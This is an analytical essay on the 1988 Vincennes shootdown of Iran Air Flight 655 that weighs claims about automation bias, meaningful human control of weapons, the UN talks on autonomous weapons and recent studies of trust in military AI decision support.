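Singer (2009) described the shootdown in *In the Loop*, an article for the Brookings Institution. The airliner kept a steady course and speed and sent signals that showed it was civilian. Aegis, designed for battles against Soviet bombers over the open North Atlantic, marked it with an icon that made it look like an Iranian F-14 and hence an "Assumed Enemy". The hard data showed that it was not a fighter, but the crew "trusted what the computer was telling them more". Aegis was in semi-automatic mode, its least autonomous setting, yet none of the 18 sailors and officers in the command crew would challenge it, and they "authorized it to fire".

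He concluded that the operators on the Vincennes, like those of Patriot, had "only veto power" and had been unwilling to use it. He was arguing against officers and officials who promised that people would always stay in the loop. He thought that promise was already losing its meaning because one operator would have to supervise many machines, an enemy could cut the link between them, and some attacks would leave no time for a person to react.

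Other writers used the passage. Harris (2012), in *Out of the Loop*, quoted the sentence about trust in a discussion of drones. Scarry (2013), a blogger critical of drones, quoted a shorter version and told readers to multiply the situation by 1,000 to picture the American drone fleet. The Stanley Center, a US policy organisation, used the case in an article on military AI, combining Singer's point about trust with the older point about a complicated display.

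The machine's role grew in successive retellings. Singer described an icon that made the airliner look like a fighter. Harris wrote that the Aegis targeting system had mistaken the airliner for a fighter. The Stanley Center wrote that the crew had trusted Aegis too much to challenge its "determination".

The tapes show that the hard data and the computer's data were the same, so Singer's main contrast between them is wrong. The only electronic cue that pointed to a fighter came from the identification supervisor's separate indicator.

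Singer also reversed the order of the labels. According to the U.S. Department of Defense, an operator labeled the aircraft hostile at 06:47, as it crossed the coast, about three minutes before another operator tagged it as an F-14.

He was more accurate about the crew's reluctance to object. Crowe wrote that nobody in the room challenged the F-14 classification except the officer who suggested a commercial aircraft. That was a serious failing, but the classification the crew failed to challenge came from a shipmate rather than the automated system.

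Singer also claimed, in brackets, that the Navy had such confidence in Aegis that the Vincennes could fire without permission from senior officers, while any other ship would have had to ask. But the rules of engagement gave this power to on-scene commanders generally, not just those on Aegis ships, when they had to act at once and had no time to consult. The Vincennes also did ask for permission.

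### Who operated the weapon

The tapes recorded the buttons that operators pressed, so they are good evidence on whether the crew merely approved something Aegis had proposed. In the last part of their flight, the Vincennes's missiles homed in on the reflection of a radar beam that the ship had to point at the target. The missile system supervisor could not assign a radar to this task until either the ship's air-warfare coordinator or the identification supervisor had authorised it.

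The table follows the U.S. Department of Defense's published timeline. Its entries come from tape, except for the entry about permission to illuminate, which comes from the coordinator's memory, and the spoken confirmation, which comes from a witness.

| Time | What the crew did | How the system responded |
|---|---|---|
| 06:52 | The coordinator asked for and received permission to illuminate the aircraft | |
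| 06:52 to 06:54 | The missile system supervisor requested a guidance radar again and again | It rejected the requests for lack of authorisation |
| 06:52 to 06:54 | The coordinator pressed "ASSIGN" and "ENGAGE" | It prompted him to select a weapon |
| 06:54:05 | Rogers turned the firing key | It sent alerts about the launchers |
| 06:54:08 | The coordinator pressed "STANDARD MISSILE" | It confirmed the order |
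| Next few seconds | The supervisor repeated his request, then asked the coordinator to confirm the order aloud | It assigned a radar and sent a launcher alert |
| 06:54:19 | The supervisor pressed "FIRING AUTHORIZE" | The first missile left three seconds later |

By a count of the timeline's entries, the system rejected 23 requests for a guidance radar before it accepted one, so the computer delayed the crew for part of the last two minutes. This did not safeguard the airliner, because the lock enforced the order of the procedure and did not check whether the target was a fighter. But the repeated button presses are hard to reconcile with a crew that passively let a machine's choice go ahead.

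The system prompted the coordinator to select a weapon because he was already trying to engage the aircraft; the prompt was not a recommendation to shoot. At least three men then had to act before a missile could launch: Rogers had to use his key, the coordinator had to choose a weapon and the supervisor had to give the final authorisation. Much of the work after launch was automated. The system switched guidance radars during the missiles' final approach, and eight seconds after the first hit it assessed the target as destroyed.

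A veto stops something that will otherwise happen. If everyone on the Vincennes had stopped operating the controls at 06:54, the ship would not have fired a missile. Singer's own definition of semi-automatic mode supports this, since it has people working with the system to judge when and at what to shoot. His phrase "only veto power" describes a Patriot battery in automatic mode much better than it describes the Vincennes.

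All this refutes the claim that the crew authorised a decision by Aegis. It leaves open whether Rogers's decision was his own in any useful sense, because a commander can turn the firing key himself and still be acting on a conclusion that was already formed when it reached him.

### The operating modes and the missing doctrine

Singer listed three modes besides semi-automatic. In "automatic special", people set priorities, such as destroying bombers before fighters, and the computer decides how to carry them out. In "automatic", operators receive the data but the system works without them. In "casualty", the system does whatever it calculates will best keep the ship from being hit.

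The firing sequence and the ship's orders both fit semi-automatic operation. Under Rogers's standing orders, only he and the tactical action officer could release weapons. Golf Whiskey, the officer running the air war for him, did not have that authority. The U.S. Department of Defense recorded one weapon in an automatic setting, a close-in gun meant for last-ditch defence, but its "hold fire" order was on. The ship's other close-in gun was out of action.

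Less is certain about the pre-set rules in the ship's doctrine. One legible rule had the system query the transponders of aircraft beyond five miles once a minute. Others covered labels, alerts, the dropping of old tracks and the radar's settings. No legible rule covers engaging targets, though such a list would naturally include one. The blacked-out first paragraph may have contained it, but this is a guess. Even if it did, an automatic firing rule was probably not in force against the airliner, because the coordinator and the missile system supervisor had to struggle with their buttons.

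The alert rules are puzzling too. One produced an alert for inbound aircraft 45 to 55 miles away, and another for those 15 to 30 miles away. Flight 655 first appeared at 47 miles, heading for the ship, and later crossed the whole second band. Yet the analysts found that no target had set off an alert during the engagement. Some further condition may have excluded the airliner, perhaps one that the censors removed. Until someone explains this, outsiders cannot be sure how the published rules worked.

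One entry in the timeline is more favourable to Singer. At 06:48, before the identification supervisor announced an F-14, the Vincennes's system designated the airliner "tactically significant". In the entry just before it, the frigate Sides reported over the data link that its weapons were on the aircraft. Fogarty did not explain whether a rule or an operator had produced the designation, or what effect it had. The designation is the closest the legible record comes to showing Aegis singling out the airliner, but it did not identify the aircraft as a fighter or recommend an attack.

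### Approval without independent information

Singer's argument is much stronger if the unreliable source is a chain of people instead of a computer. Crist wrote that Rogers practised "command by negation", a naval arrangement in which subordinates act on their own judgement unless overruled, and that this made him rely even more on Golf Whiskey. Rogers still had to release the missiles himself. But his officers gave him a complete picture of the air war, which stood unless he chose to question it, so he held something like a veto over them.

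Rogers could have checked what his crew told him, but he would have had to turn from the surface fight to do so. Crist estimated that Rogers really had less than a minute to decide. A captain in that position can check one or two things, and he had no particular reason to choose altitude.

The task force commander was less able to check the Vincennes's report. At 06:51 he agreed to the attack on condition that the ship warned the aircraft first. His flagship was at a pier in Bahrain with its data link down, and according to the U.S. Department of Defense, he "could not verify" the report in the time available.

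Fogarty listed three things the commander had considered: the Vincennes had identified the aircraft as an F-14, it had reported the aircraft inbound, and he had told the ship to give a warning. The first two came from the officers asking for his agreement and the third was his own instruction, so his agreement added no evidence about what the aircraft was.

The commander might have had a little more information. His staff had airline schedules and routes in the operations office but did not plot them in the room where they followed the battle. Flight 655 was 27 minutes late, so the schedule would not have settled the matter, but it might have prompted someone to ask whether the contact was the delayed flight. Twelve minutes earlier, when the Vincennes wanted to open fire on the gunboats, the commander had first asked the ship to verify that the boats were not leaving. He apparently asked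 no comparable question about the aircraft.

Fogarty thought the commander was right to concur, given the information he had, his confidence in Rogers and the capabilities of the Vincennes. The last reason gives Singer some support. Carlson, the captain of the Sides, had also assumed that Aegis gave the Vincennes a better picture than his own. The system's reputation may well have made officers outside the ship slower to question it, even though the men inside were not following its data. Two officers are thin evidence for a general effect, but this form of trust in the machine fits the record better than the one Singer described.

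The commander only partly fits the strict sense of a nominal check. He lacked information and had little time, but he had the standing to refuse and used it to attach a condition. Rogers probably did not formally need his approval, since the rules let an on-scene commander act alone in an emergency. The danger in such a case is that a second person's approval makes a decision look better supported than it is.

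A chain of command could lose good information as easily as it could pass on bad information. Two operators on the Sides thought the aircraft was a pilgrim flight. One of them recalled that they had told their tactical action officer, but the officer did not remember hearing it. Carlson reached the right conclusion on his own, so the lapse did no harm on that ship.

### Four conditions for meaningful human control

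States, campaigners and scholars disagree about what meaningful human control requires, but four conditions come up often. The person needs adequate information, enough time, an understanding of the weapon and the situation, and the power to refuse. The table applies these conditions to the two men whose agreement mattered most.

| Condition | Captain Rogers | Task force commander |
|---|---|---|
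| Information | Correct data aboard, false reports from his officers | The ship's own account |
| Time | About 3 minutes 40 seconds after he learned of the aircraft, with under a minute at the end | About three minutes between the request and the firing key |
| Understanding | Knew the weapon and the rules, but left the read-outs to his operators and misjudged the airway | Knew the rules, and had discussed the crowded civil air traffic with Rogers |
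| Power to refuse | Yes; he held his fire at 20 miles | Yes; he required a warning first |

The clearest finding is that the crew had the power to refuse to fire, which counts against Singer's view. Rogers waited until the aircraft was well within 15 miles, and Fogarty thought this delay showed that Rogers appreciated how serious the consequences would be.

Information is the hardest condition to judge. Rogers satisfied it if the correct data only had to be within reach, but that standard is very weak. Requiring him to have received and believed the data would be too strict, because every honest mistake would then count as a loss of control. A more sensible test is whether someone in his position could have found the truth with reasonable effort in the time he had. Rogers comes close to passing this test, because a look at one number might have exposed the error, but the commander fails it.

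Rogers was short of time for several reasons, most of which did not come from the weapon itself. Crowe pointed out that the long range of the Aegis radar normally gives a crew more time to consider a contact, but a ship close to an airfield loses much of this advantage. Rogers was also in the middle of a gun battle. A rule about weapon design could not have given him more time, though a rule about where and when commanders may use weapons might have. The unmoved range gate and the wrong button presses suggest that the crew understood the system less well than their captain did.

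### Whether a human check is worth having

*Meaning-less Human Control*, a 2021 Drone Wars study by Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts, moved the discussion from a single crew to air defence as a whole. It catalogued the automated and autonomous features of existing air defence systems and examined operators' role in targeting. It treated Flight 655 together with Malaysia Airlines Flight 17, destroyed over Ukraine in 2014, and the Ukrainian airliner that Iranian forces shot down near Tehran in 2020. As the title suggests, Bode and Watts doubted that human control over such systems is meaningful.

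Air defence is a good place to study human control of weapons. Militaries have used automated systems there for decades, so their practices may set the working standard for human control before any treaty does. The Vincennes shootdown shows how bad the conditions for judgement can become. It is weaker evidence that automation caused those conditions, since the crew chose the target and worked the controls, and missile shootdowns of three airliners can have three different causes.

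A study of disasters also leaves out the occasions when people acted correctly or made less deadly mistakes. The U.S. Department of Defense counted at least 1,775 commercial flights through one air traffic centre in the Gulf region in a single week of July 1988. American ships let nearly all such traffic pass without a challenge. Even a challenge could be dangerous. On 8 June the USS Halyburton repeatedly warned an aircraft landing at Dubai. A British Airways flight answered, turned as the ship directed and had a near miss with another airliner. The American embassy later apologised.

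There is also a philosophical argument that a commander in Rogers's position may not be fully a moral agent. It builds on the Chinese Room, a thought experiment John Searle published in 1980, in which a person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers Chinese messages by following a rule book. People outside think they are talking to someone who understands, but the person is only matching symbols. A commander who receives "F-14, descending, not answering" and returns "fire" can look rather similar if he has no way to connect the words to the aircraft they are supposed to describe.

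The comparison fits the admiral in Bahrain better than it fits Rogers, but it fits neither man very well. Both knew what an F-14 was and what a missile would do to it. They had no way to check whether the reports were true, which is the ordinary position of anyone who relies on testimony, such as a judge. If relying on other people's reports removed moral agency, no admiral would ever have had it. The argument is more useful as a demand that designers and staffs make it possible for a commander to trace an important claim back to its source. It also has an admitted gap, since philosophers have tests for ruling out moral agency but no agreed test for confirming it.

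Cummings had warned in 2006 about operators deferring to computers, but in 2019 she argued that human control is no safeguard when the humans err. She wanted more attention to certifying that a weapon works properly before anyone uses it. The Vincennes case supports this argument far better than it supports Singer's. The crew got the altitude wrong even though the computer had it right, so adding more people to the several already between the sensor and the missile would not obviously have helped.

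But a system can track a target accurately and still misjudge what it is. A firing rule that relied on the label "assumed enemy", a closing course and a silent radio would also have fired on Flight 655, possibly at 20 miles, where Rogers waited, whereas a rule that relied on the high speed in the published identification doctrine would have spared it. The tapes cannot show what an autonomous Aegis would have done, because nobody wrote its firing rule. Certification has the same difficulty, since testers would have to anticipate a late airliner climbing over a gun battle.

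In a 2016 report on operational risk, Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who has worked on Pentagon policy for autonomous weapons, gave another reason to keep people involved. A person may be no more accurate than a machine, but can notice that something has gone wrong and stop. A faulty autonomous weapon might go on attacking the wrong targets until it ran out of ammunition, and every weapon with the same software might share the fault. On this view, the loss of one airliner, terrible as it was, was a limited failure, because the crew's false belief concerned one track on one morning. Human control did not save the passengers of Flight 655, though, since a person who can keep a mistake from being repeated may still make it once.

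Scharre's book *Army of None* includes the best-known case of a person correctly overruling an automated warning. In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov was on duty when a satellite system warned of American missiles. He checked the warning against ground radars, which detected nothing, put the odds of a real attack at 50/50 and told his superiors that the system was malfunctioning. He was right, since sunlight reflected from clouds had triggered the alarm.

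Petrov had a second, independent set of sensors, and nobody near him was calling out that the missiles were getting closer. He still thought the odds that the alarm was false were only about even. People can stop a machine's error, as he did, but they can also make an error the machine did not, as the Vincennes crew did. Both cases are reasons to ask what independent evidence the person will have, but they don't show how often people succeed.

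### How the UN talks and US policy word human control

American policy uses looser language than "meaningful human control". The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each shot. Certain systems that defend ships and bases against sudden or massed attacks under an operator's supervision are also exempt from the directive's special senior-level review. Aegis does this kind of work in its automatic modes.

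The Vincennes would probably satisfy this wording. Trained officers exercised judgement at every stage, under rules they had studied, with a weapon that worked as they directed. Anyone who thinks the shootdown showed a lack of human control needs a standard that also covers the quality of the officers' information.

The international talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. A group of governmental experts had until the end of 2026 to agree on elements of an instrument. Early that year, negotiators were considering two formulas for human control, "meaningful human control" and "context-appropriate human judgement and control". According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, one delegation wanted to prohibit systems that did not allow for one or the other. Some participants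 complained that the draft had lost earlier language on predictability, traceability and reliability.

"Context-appropriate" is sensible in one way, because a minefield, a drone and a ship's air defences need different arrangements. But it also lets a navy argue that a captain with minutes to act needs only as much control as those minutes allow. By that standard, human control on the Vincennes would again count as adequate. Traceability matters more to this case than its place in the debate suggests, since an officer who could have traced "F-14" or "descending" to its source might have found the mistake.

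The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Its chair told a preparatory meeting that this completed three years of work, and another speaker noted that the agreed elements left open what kind of instrument they would form (United Nations, 2026). Stop Killer Robots (2026), which campaigns for a treaty, counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text.

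The treaty's review conference was scheduled for 16 to 20 November (Travers, 2026, *Regulating ‘Killer Robots’*) but ended on the Saturday. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed, without success, that it open negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability. *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026), an Associated Press report published by WFTV, describes an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, with no commitment to binding rules.

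The verb was a compromise reached after some delegations objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, which drew on the Swiss broadcaster RTS. The article gives the chosen verb as "develop", apparently another translation of the same word. Most countries wanted a legally binding agreement, but the United States and Russia opposed one. The conference president said the next two years' work would clarify which weapons humanitarian law allows states to prohibit and which they can only regulate. States that want the text to specify what information an operator must have can press for that during this work, but the convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block the result.

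## From 2024: the case in writing on AI decision support

Singer and those who followed him thought the crew had trusted the computer too much. Some recent writers on artificial intelligence use the shootdown to argue the opposite. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, write that Aegis "correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner" and that the crew rejected this and substituted a wrong judgment of their own. They offer it as an example of algorithm aversion, in which people choose their own judgment over the output of a more reliable automated system.

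Kahn and colleagues write about decision-support systems, software that sorts data or recommends an action and leaves the decision to a person. The main worry about such software is that people will follow it too readily. By October 2024, nearly 60 countries had endorsed a declaration on military AI that asks states to train personnel against automation bias, and a 2025 draft from the UN talks on autonomous weapons contained a similar request. Kahn and colleagues share this concern, but argue that ignoring a correct system can do just as much harm. They use the Vincennes as an example of that harm, so it matters whether Aegis gave the crew an identification at all.

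### How a correct altitude became a correct identification

Kahn and colleagues took the claim from CSET's 2024 report on automation bias, of which Lauren Kahn was also the first author. According to that report, Aegis worked correctly and identified the aircraft as a civilian one climbing after take-off, but the crew "did not seem to recognize the information". In 2026, Kahn and colleagues wrote that the crew had "rejected" it. People can only reject information they have noticed, so the later account describes a decision to overrule Aegis rather than a possible lapse of attention.

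The 2024 report encouraged this reading by presenting the Vincennes in its introduction as a case in which "a bias against the automation" caused harm. But CSET noted in an endnote that the Navy's later research on decisions under stress pointed to other sources of error, including the design of the Aegis interface and confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits an existing belief. Kahn and colleagues left out that qualification when they repeated the example.

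CSET relied on a magazine article for what Aegis identified, Anthony Tingle's *The Human-Machine Team Failed Vincennes* (2019), first published in the US Naval Institute's *Proceedings* in July 2018. Tingle asked why advanced technology and experienced people had together made a fatal error. That question attributes the failure to the combination of the two, a broader diagnosis than a crew overruling a correct machine. CSET cited the Navy's investigation two notes earlier for the stress the crew were under, but not for the identification.

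The other half of the claim, that Aegis worked correctly, goes back to leaks in August 1988, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Report to Show Human Error in Downing of Airbus, ABC Says* and Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines*. According to these accounts, Aegis had the right speed and altitude, which is a much weaker claim than that it recognised an airliner.

### Whether there was anything to reject

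Crowe's reminder that Aegis "was never advertised" as able to identify types of aircraft answers the claim directly. He added that the sensors had given no clear sign that the aircraft was not an F-14. The second remark helped his defence of Rogers. The first is easier to accept because other evidence supports it.

Some of that evidence is in CSET's 2024 report itself. In its table of Aegis functions, either the user evaluates a radar track and assigns its identity by hand, or a pre-set rule assigns one based on the track's location, speed, course and transponder replies. The table's example identities are friend, unknown and hostile, not "civilian airliner". On 3 July the operators assigned Flight 655's identity themselves, first as "unknown assumed enemy" and then as F-14, so any identification Aegis displayed was the crew's own mistake.

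Aegis had data consistent with an airliner, and the man who called "possible COMAIR" suspected a commercial flight because of that data. But he made that inference himself, and none of the data ruled out an F-14.

The altitude is more likely to be something the crew rejected, because Aegis had a definite and correct figure for it. Fogarty thought that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the command and decision system, which is the strongest official support for Kahn and colleagues' reading. But Golf Whiskey relied on his colleagues and did not consult the figure he is supposed to have overruled. Rogers left the read-outs to his operators, which is hard to call distrust of the equipment.

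That leaves the tactical information coordinator, who did have the altitude in front of him. If he or his listeners confused range with altitude, he did not reject the displayed figure. He discarded it only if the investigation's psychological hypothesis, scenario fulfilment, is right, and then he did so unconsciously. A person in that state might treat a lookout's report the same way, so this is closer to the confirmation bias in CSET's endnote than to aversion to algorithms. He came closest to setting aside a machine's evidence when he kept identifying the aircraft as an F-14 after his own transponder query, but the Mode III reply did not contradict that identification.

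The same report describes a clearer case of people failing to act on a correct output. In 2009, ice on Air France Flight 447 disrupted the aircraft's speed measurements and the autopilot shut off. The pilots then put the aircraft into a stall and did not recognise it, although the computer was warning them of one. CSET blames both human error and a system that produced so many alerts that the pilots struggled to understand what was happening, so even "rejected" may be too strong. But the stall warning was specific and correct, whereas Aegis gave the Vincennes crew no warning that the aircraft was not a fighter or that the spoken altitudes were wrong.

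The Vincennes shootdown still shows that people can have accurate data and make little use of it, with fatal results. The remedy depends on why they made little use of it. If the crew had distrusted Aegis, the Navy could have shown them how reliable it was. But the senior officers did not look at the altitude, so Crowe's proposals to put it on the large screens and to have an officer confirm critical reports suited the problem better.

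### Opposite biases in the Army and the Navy

CSET used the shootdown mainly to compare the Navy and the Army, whose Aegis and Patriot weapons have similar automated functions. Kahn and her co-authors argued that the Army had organised itself to favour the system's decisions and the Navy to favour people's, and that both approaches had led to disaster. They concluded more broadly that keeping a "human-in-the-loop" cannot prevent every accident.

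The evidence about Patriot was good. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default, and a 2005 Defense Science Board review found that the system's operating philosophy, displays and software were poorly suited to the mission. In some of the 2003 incidents, the system was only in semi-automatic mode, and an operator confirmed a wrong identification.

The evidence about the Navy is thinner. The report infers from staffing, doctrine and training that sailors learned to be sceptical of Aegis. It is right that several sailors took part in identifying each track, but its main training document is a manual from September 1991, more than three years after the shootdown. The passage it quotes warns that transponder equipment may be faulty, but also tells crews that they must assume a contact is an enemy if it does not reply and time is short. That rule leaves little room for human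 judgment, and it would not have covered Flight 655, whose transponder did reply.

Ding's *Machine Failing*, also from 2024, treated the same two weapons as examples of one problem. It grouped the Vincennes with the Patriot shootdowns, the 2017 collision of the USS McCain and the performance of software during the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, as accidents that began with how the government had acquired its software. CSET's comparison emphasises users' habits, while Ding's emphasises the software they received. The two are compatible but suggest different spending priorities for a navy.

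### The survey of nine countries

The experimental evidence on how people treat AI advice does not depend on the Vincennes. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. The clues were the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail.

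After five practice rounds with feedback, participants did ten timed rounds, in which they had ten or seven seconds to answer and part of the aircraft was hidden. After answering, in most rounds, they received a recommendation from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers varied at random whether the advice was right. They also varied whether they described the adviser as having had "extensive testing and training" or as still being tested and trained.

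Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. Horowitz and Kahn had predicted that people who knew nothing about AI would be wary of it, people who knew a little would rely on it too much, and people who knew the most would be better calibrated. The results roughly matched this prediction. When the adviser was an AI, the estimated chance of participants changing their answer was 20 per cent for those with the least background in AI, 25 per cent at the peak and 16 per cent for those with the most.

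These figures count every switch, whether the advice was right or wrong. Switching from a wrong answer to a right one does not show bias, so the curve measures willingness to take advice from AI more than automation bias. The estimate for the best-informed people is also less certain than the rest, because only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both of the survey's AI knowledge questions correctly.

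Another result is more relevant to the Vincennes. When the adviser was still being tested, people switched more often on an AI's advice, but when it was well tested and trained, they switched more often on a human's. Golf Whiskey was listening to men he considered reliable, so in the experiment's terms he received wrong advice from a trusted human analyst. For Kahn and colleagues' account to hold, he would have to have received correct advice from an AI.

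### The West Point experiment

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They invited 529 cadets from a compulsory international relations course, offering a tiny amount of course credit, and 236 completed the survey. They compared these cadets with the 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

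| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Year of the survey | 2025 | 2022 |
| Average accuracy in the practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Net agreement that AI is more accurate than humans | −6.9 points | +26.6 points |
| Easier AI rounds in which they switched to wrong advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of following wrong AI advice, after adjustment | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Easier AI rounds counted as algorithm aversion | 44.4% | 45.1% |

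The researchers counted errors only in the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture. On their measure, the cadets showed less than half as much automation bias as the public. The difference remained after they adjusted for sex, age, practice accuracy, trust in AI and knowledge of AI. They had also expected military training to reduce algorithm aversion, but the groups did not differ significantly.

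The result on automation bias is fairly persuasive. With only two possible answers, wrong advice contradicts participants only if their first answer was right. The cadets were better at the task, so they probably had more chances to give up a right answer because of wrong advice, yet they did so less often.

It's less clear why the cadets and the public differed. Kahn and colleagues suggest military education and training with AI, but say they cannot prove it. In their model, knowledge of AI did not significantly predict who followed wrong advice. The cadets were also American and mostly male, and they took the survey three years after the public sample, which came from nine countries. The public's practice accuracy was barely better than guessing. People who are guessing have good reason to accept advice, so some of what the study counts as bias may have been a reasonable response to a hard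 task.

The cadets also paid more attention than the public to how well tested the adviser was said to be. They switched in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the researchers described it as extensively tested and in 4.6 per cent when they did not, while the public's rate hardly differed. Paying attention to testing is a good habit in an officer, but it could not help the cadets identify correct advice in this experiment, because the researchers randomised whether the advice was right separately from the description.

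Both groups responded similarly to AI and human advisers. The cadets switched in 6.5 per cent of rounds with an AI and 6.1 per cent with a human, and the public switched in 12.1 per cent with an AI and 11.1 per cent with a human. Neither difference was statistically significant. Much of what the study calls automation bias may therefore be a general tendency to take advice, which is also the weakness that best fits the officers on the Vincennes.

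The figures for algorithm aversion are much harder to interpret. The researchers say they looked at rounds in which the AI contradicted a participant's first answer. But their totals, 516 rounds for the cadets and 1,592 for the public, are about what one would expect if they had counted all the easier rounds with AI advice. The advice should have been right in about half of these. If so, the researchers counted participants as rejecting correct advice in roughly nine out of ten rounds where they received it.

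That is implausible for cadets who identified 77 per cent of the practice aircraft correctly. Most of them would already have given the right answer and had no reason to change it. The aversion figures therefore appear to include many people who agreed with the AI. Unless the totals have another explanation, the study doesn't support its finding that aversion was far more common than automation bias, or provide much evidence on whether cadets and civilians differ in it.

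The definition is also a problem, because the term applies only when the system is the more reliable judge. An AI that is right half the time in a task with two answers is no better than guessing, and the average cadet did much better in practice. Ignoring the AI was a mistake in particular rounds, but it would have served a cadet well as a general policy. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge the related limit that their measure cannot separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's own answer.

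The experiment could not test omission errors either, because participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice. The participants were also cadets looking at pictures for course credit, so the results may not apply to officers in a gun battle. The authors propose further studies with serving officers, enlisted leaders and teams. Studies of teams would be the most relevant to the Vincennes, where the false altitude passed through two people before it reached the captain.

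### Targeting in the war against Iran

Kahn and colleagues published their study during an argument about how the United States had used AI in its 2026 war against Iran. They cite reporting that US Central Command relied heavily on the Maven Smart System, which combines machine learning with data from many sources to help find targets. Maven reportedly gave senior commanders information in minutes that had once taken hours or days, and helped them strike thousands of targets in a short time. Earlier, 20 people using Maven in an Army corps had matched the performance of a targeting cell that needed more than 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

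Critics of this use of AI mainly feared that people would approve whatever the software suggested. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, made that case to Congress in an April 2026 paper. The group said that the operations in Iran had produced documented targeting errors and that it was unclear whether analysts could properly assess the AI's recommendations. It cited a letter from senators to Secretary of War Pete Hegseth. The paper does not trace any particular strike to a bad recommendation, and an error in an AI-assisted campaign may have other causes, such as old intelligence.

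Kahn and colleagues cite the Vincennes to warn against ignoring a machine that is right. Americans for Responsible Innovation mentions Aegis only as an example of older automation and uses Patriot as its main case of failed supervision. Patriot suits its argument better because it produced false tracks and wrong classifications for people to accept.

Americans for Responsible Innovation mainly proposed a law requiring at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could obtain waivers, and some urgent defensive systems would be exempt. The group based the figure partly on a laboratory study of how long drivers need to understand a traffic situation in an automated car. Drivers in the study learned little in under three seconds and gained little more after about seven. But the paper says that ten seconds was too short for Patriot operators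 to exercise real control, which makes five seconds look low for a military decision.

Rogers had more than three and a half minutes, many times what the rule requires. Golf Whiskey could have spent five seconds watching the altitude, but nothing made him do so. The group concedes that time is not enough without training, good displays and a command culture in which people are expected to question the system. The Vincennes case is better evidence for that concession than for the five-second rule.

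### Where the comparison with AI targeting holds

A system that recommends targets gives its users an answer, which Aegis did not do for Flight 655. An analyst can accept a wrong recommendation or dismiss a right one, so automation bias and algorithm aversion both apply more directly to this work than to the shootdown. The risk of each also depends on how often the system is right, and the Vincennes case provides no figure for that.

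The errors may also be harder to find. Americans for Responsible Innovation contrasts the fixed rules of Aegis and Patriot with machine-learning models, which engineers train on examples and whose reasoning they often cannot trace. According to the group, Maven's image recognition was trained on pictures from the Middle East and Afghanistan, and was of little use for following refugees in Ukraine until its developers added images from there. The contrast is slightly overstated, since Patriot's fixed rules also failed in airspace their designers had not planned for, but the basic difference is real. Anyone on the Vincennes who looked at the altitude would have seen a measurement that the airliner's own transponder confirmed, whereas a model's confidence score is only another output of the same model. To test it, an analyst needs the original image or another source.

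The time pressure was also different. Rogers could not delay the aircraft flying towards him. Staff working through a list of buildings can usually wait, although they may have less time for a target that can move, such as a missile launcher. If analysts have only seconds for each target, their commanders have probably chosen that pace. The Vincennes is therefore a weak justification for hurried review in a planned bombing campaign.

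People can also mistake a commander's decision for the machine's. Kahn and colleagues discuss Lavender, an Israeli system that identifies suspected militants in Gaza as potential targets. They think early reports that its operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong, and that the way Israel used it reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders were prepared to accept. If so, the problem lay in a policy. The airliner's first label, "unknown assumed enemy", also came from a policy, in that case a standing order. Modern software could easily show such a label beside a model's output, so an analyst should be able to see whether it came from a sensor, a model, a colleague or a rule.

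Clearer statements of what a system cannot do would help as well. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants each military AI system to come with a document listing its training data, known failures and unsuitable uses. A simpler document for Aegis could have stated that the system measured an aircraft's movement but did not determine its type. That might have given the captain of the Sides and the admiral in Bahrain more reason to ask how the Vincennes crew had identified the aircraft as an F-14.

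The people between the software and the commander need as much attention as the software. A target may pass from a model to an analyst, a lawyer and several officers, and a doubtful identification can sound more certain at each step. A second person did not help much in Skitka's simulator. Additional reviewers are most useful if they have separate evidence and time to examine it.

An inquiry into a wrong strike would also need better records of what those people saw and did than Fogarty had of the senior officers' consoles and the coordinator's reports. For an AI-assisted strike, the records would need to show which recommendation the analyst saw, what other evidence the analyst opened and how long the review took. Without them, investigators could establish whether the model was right but not why anyone believed it.
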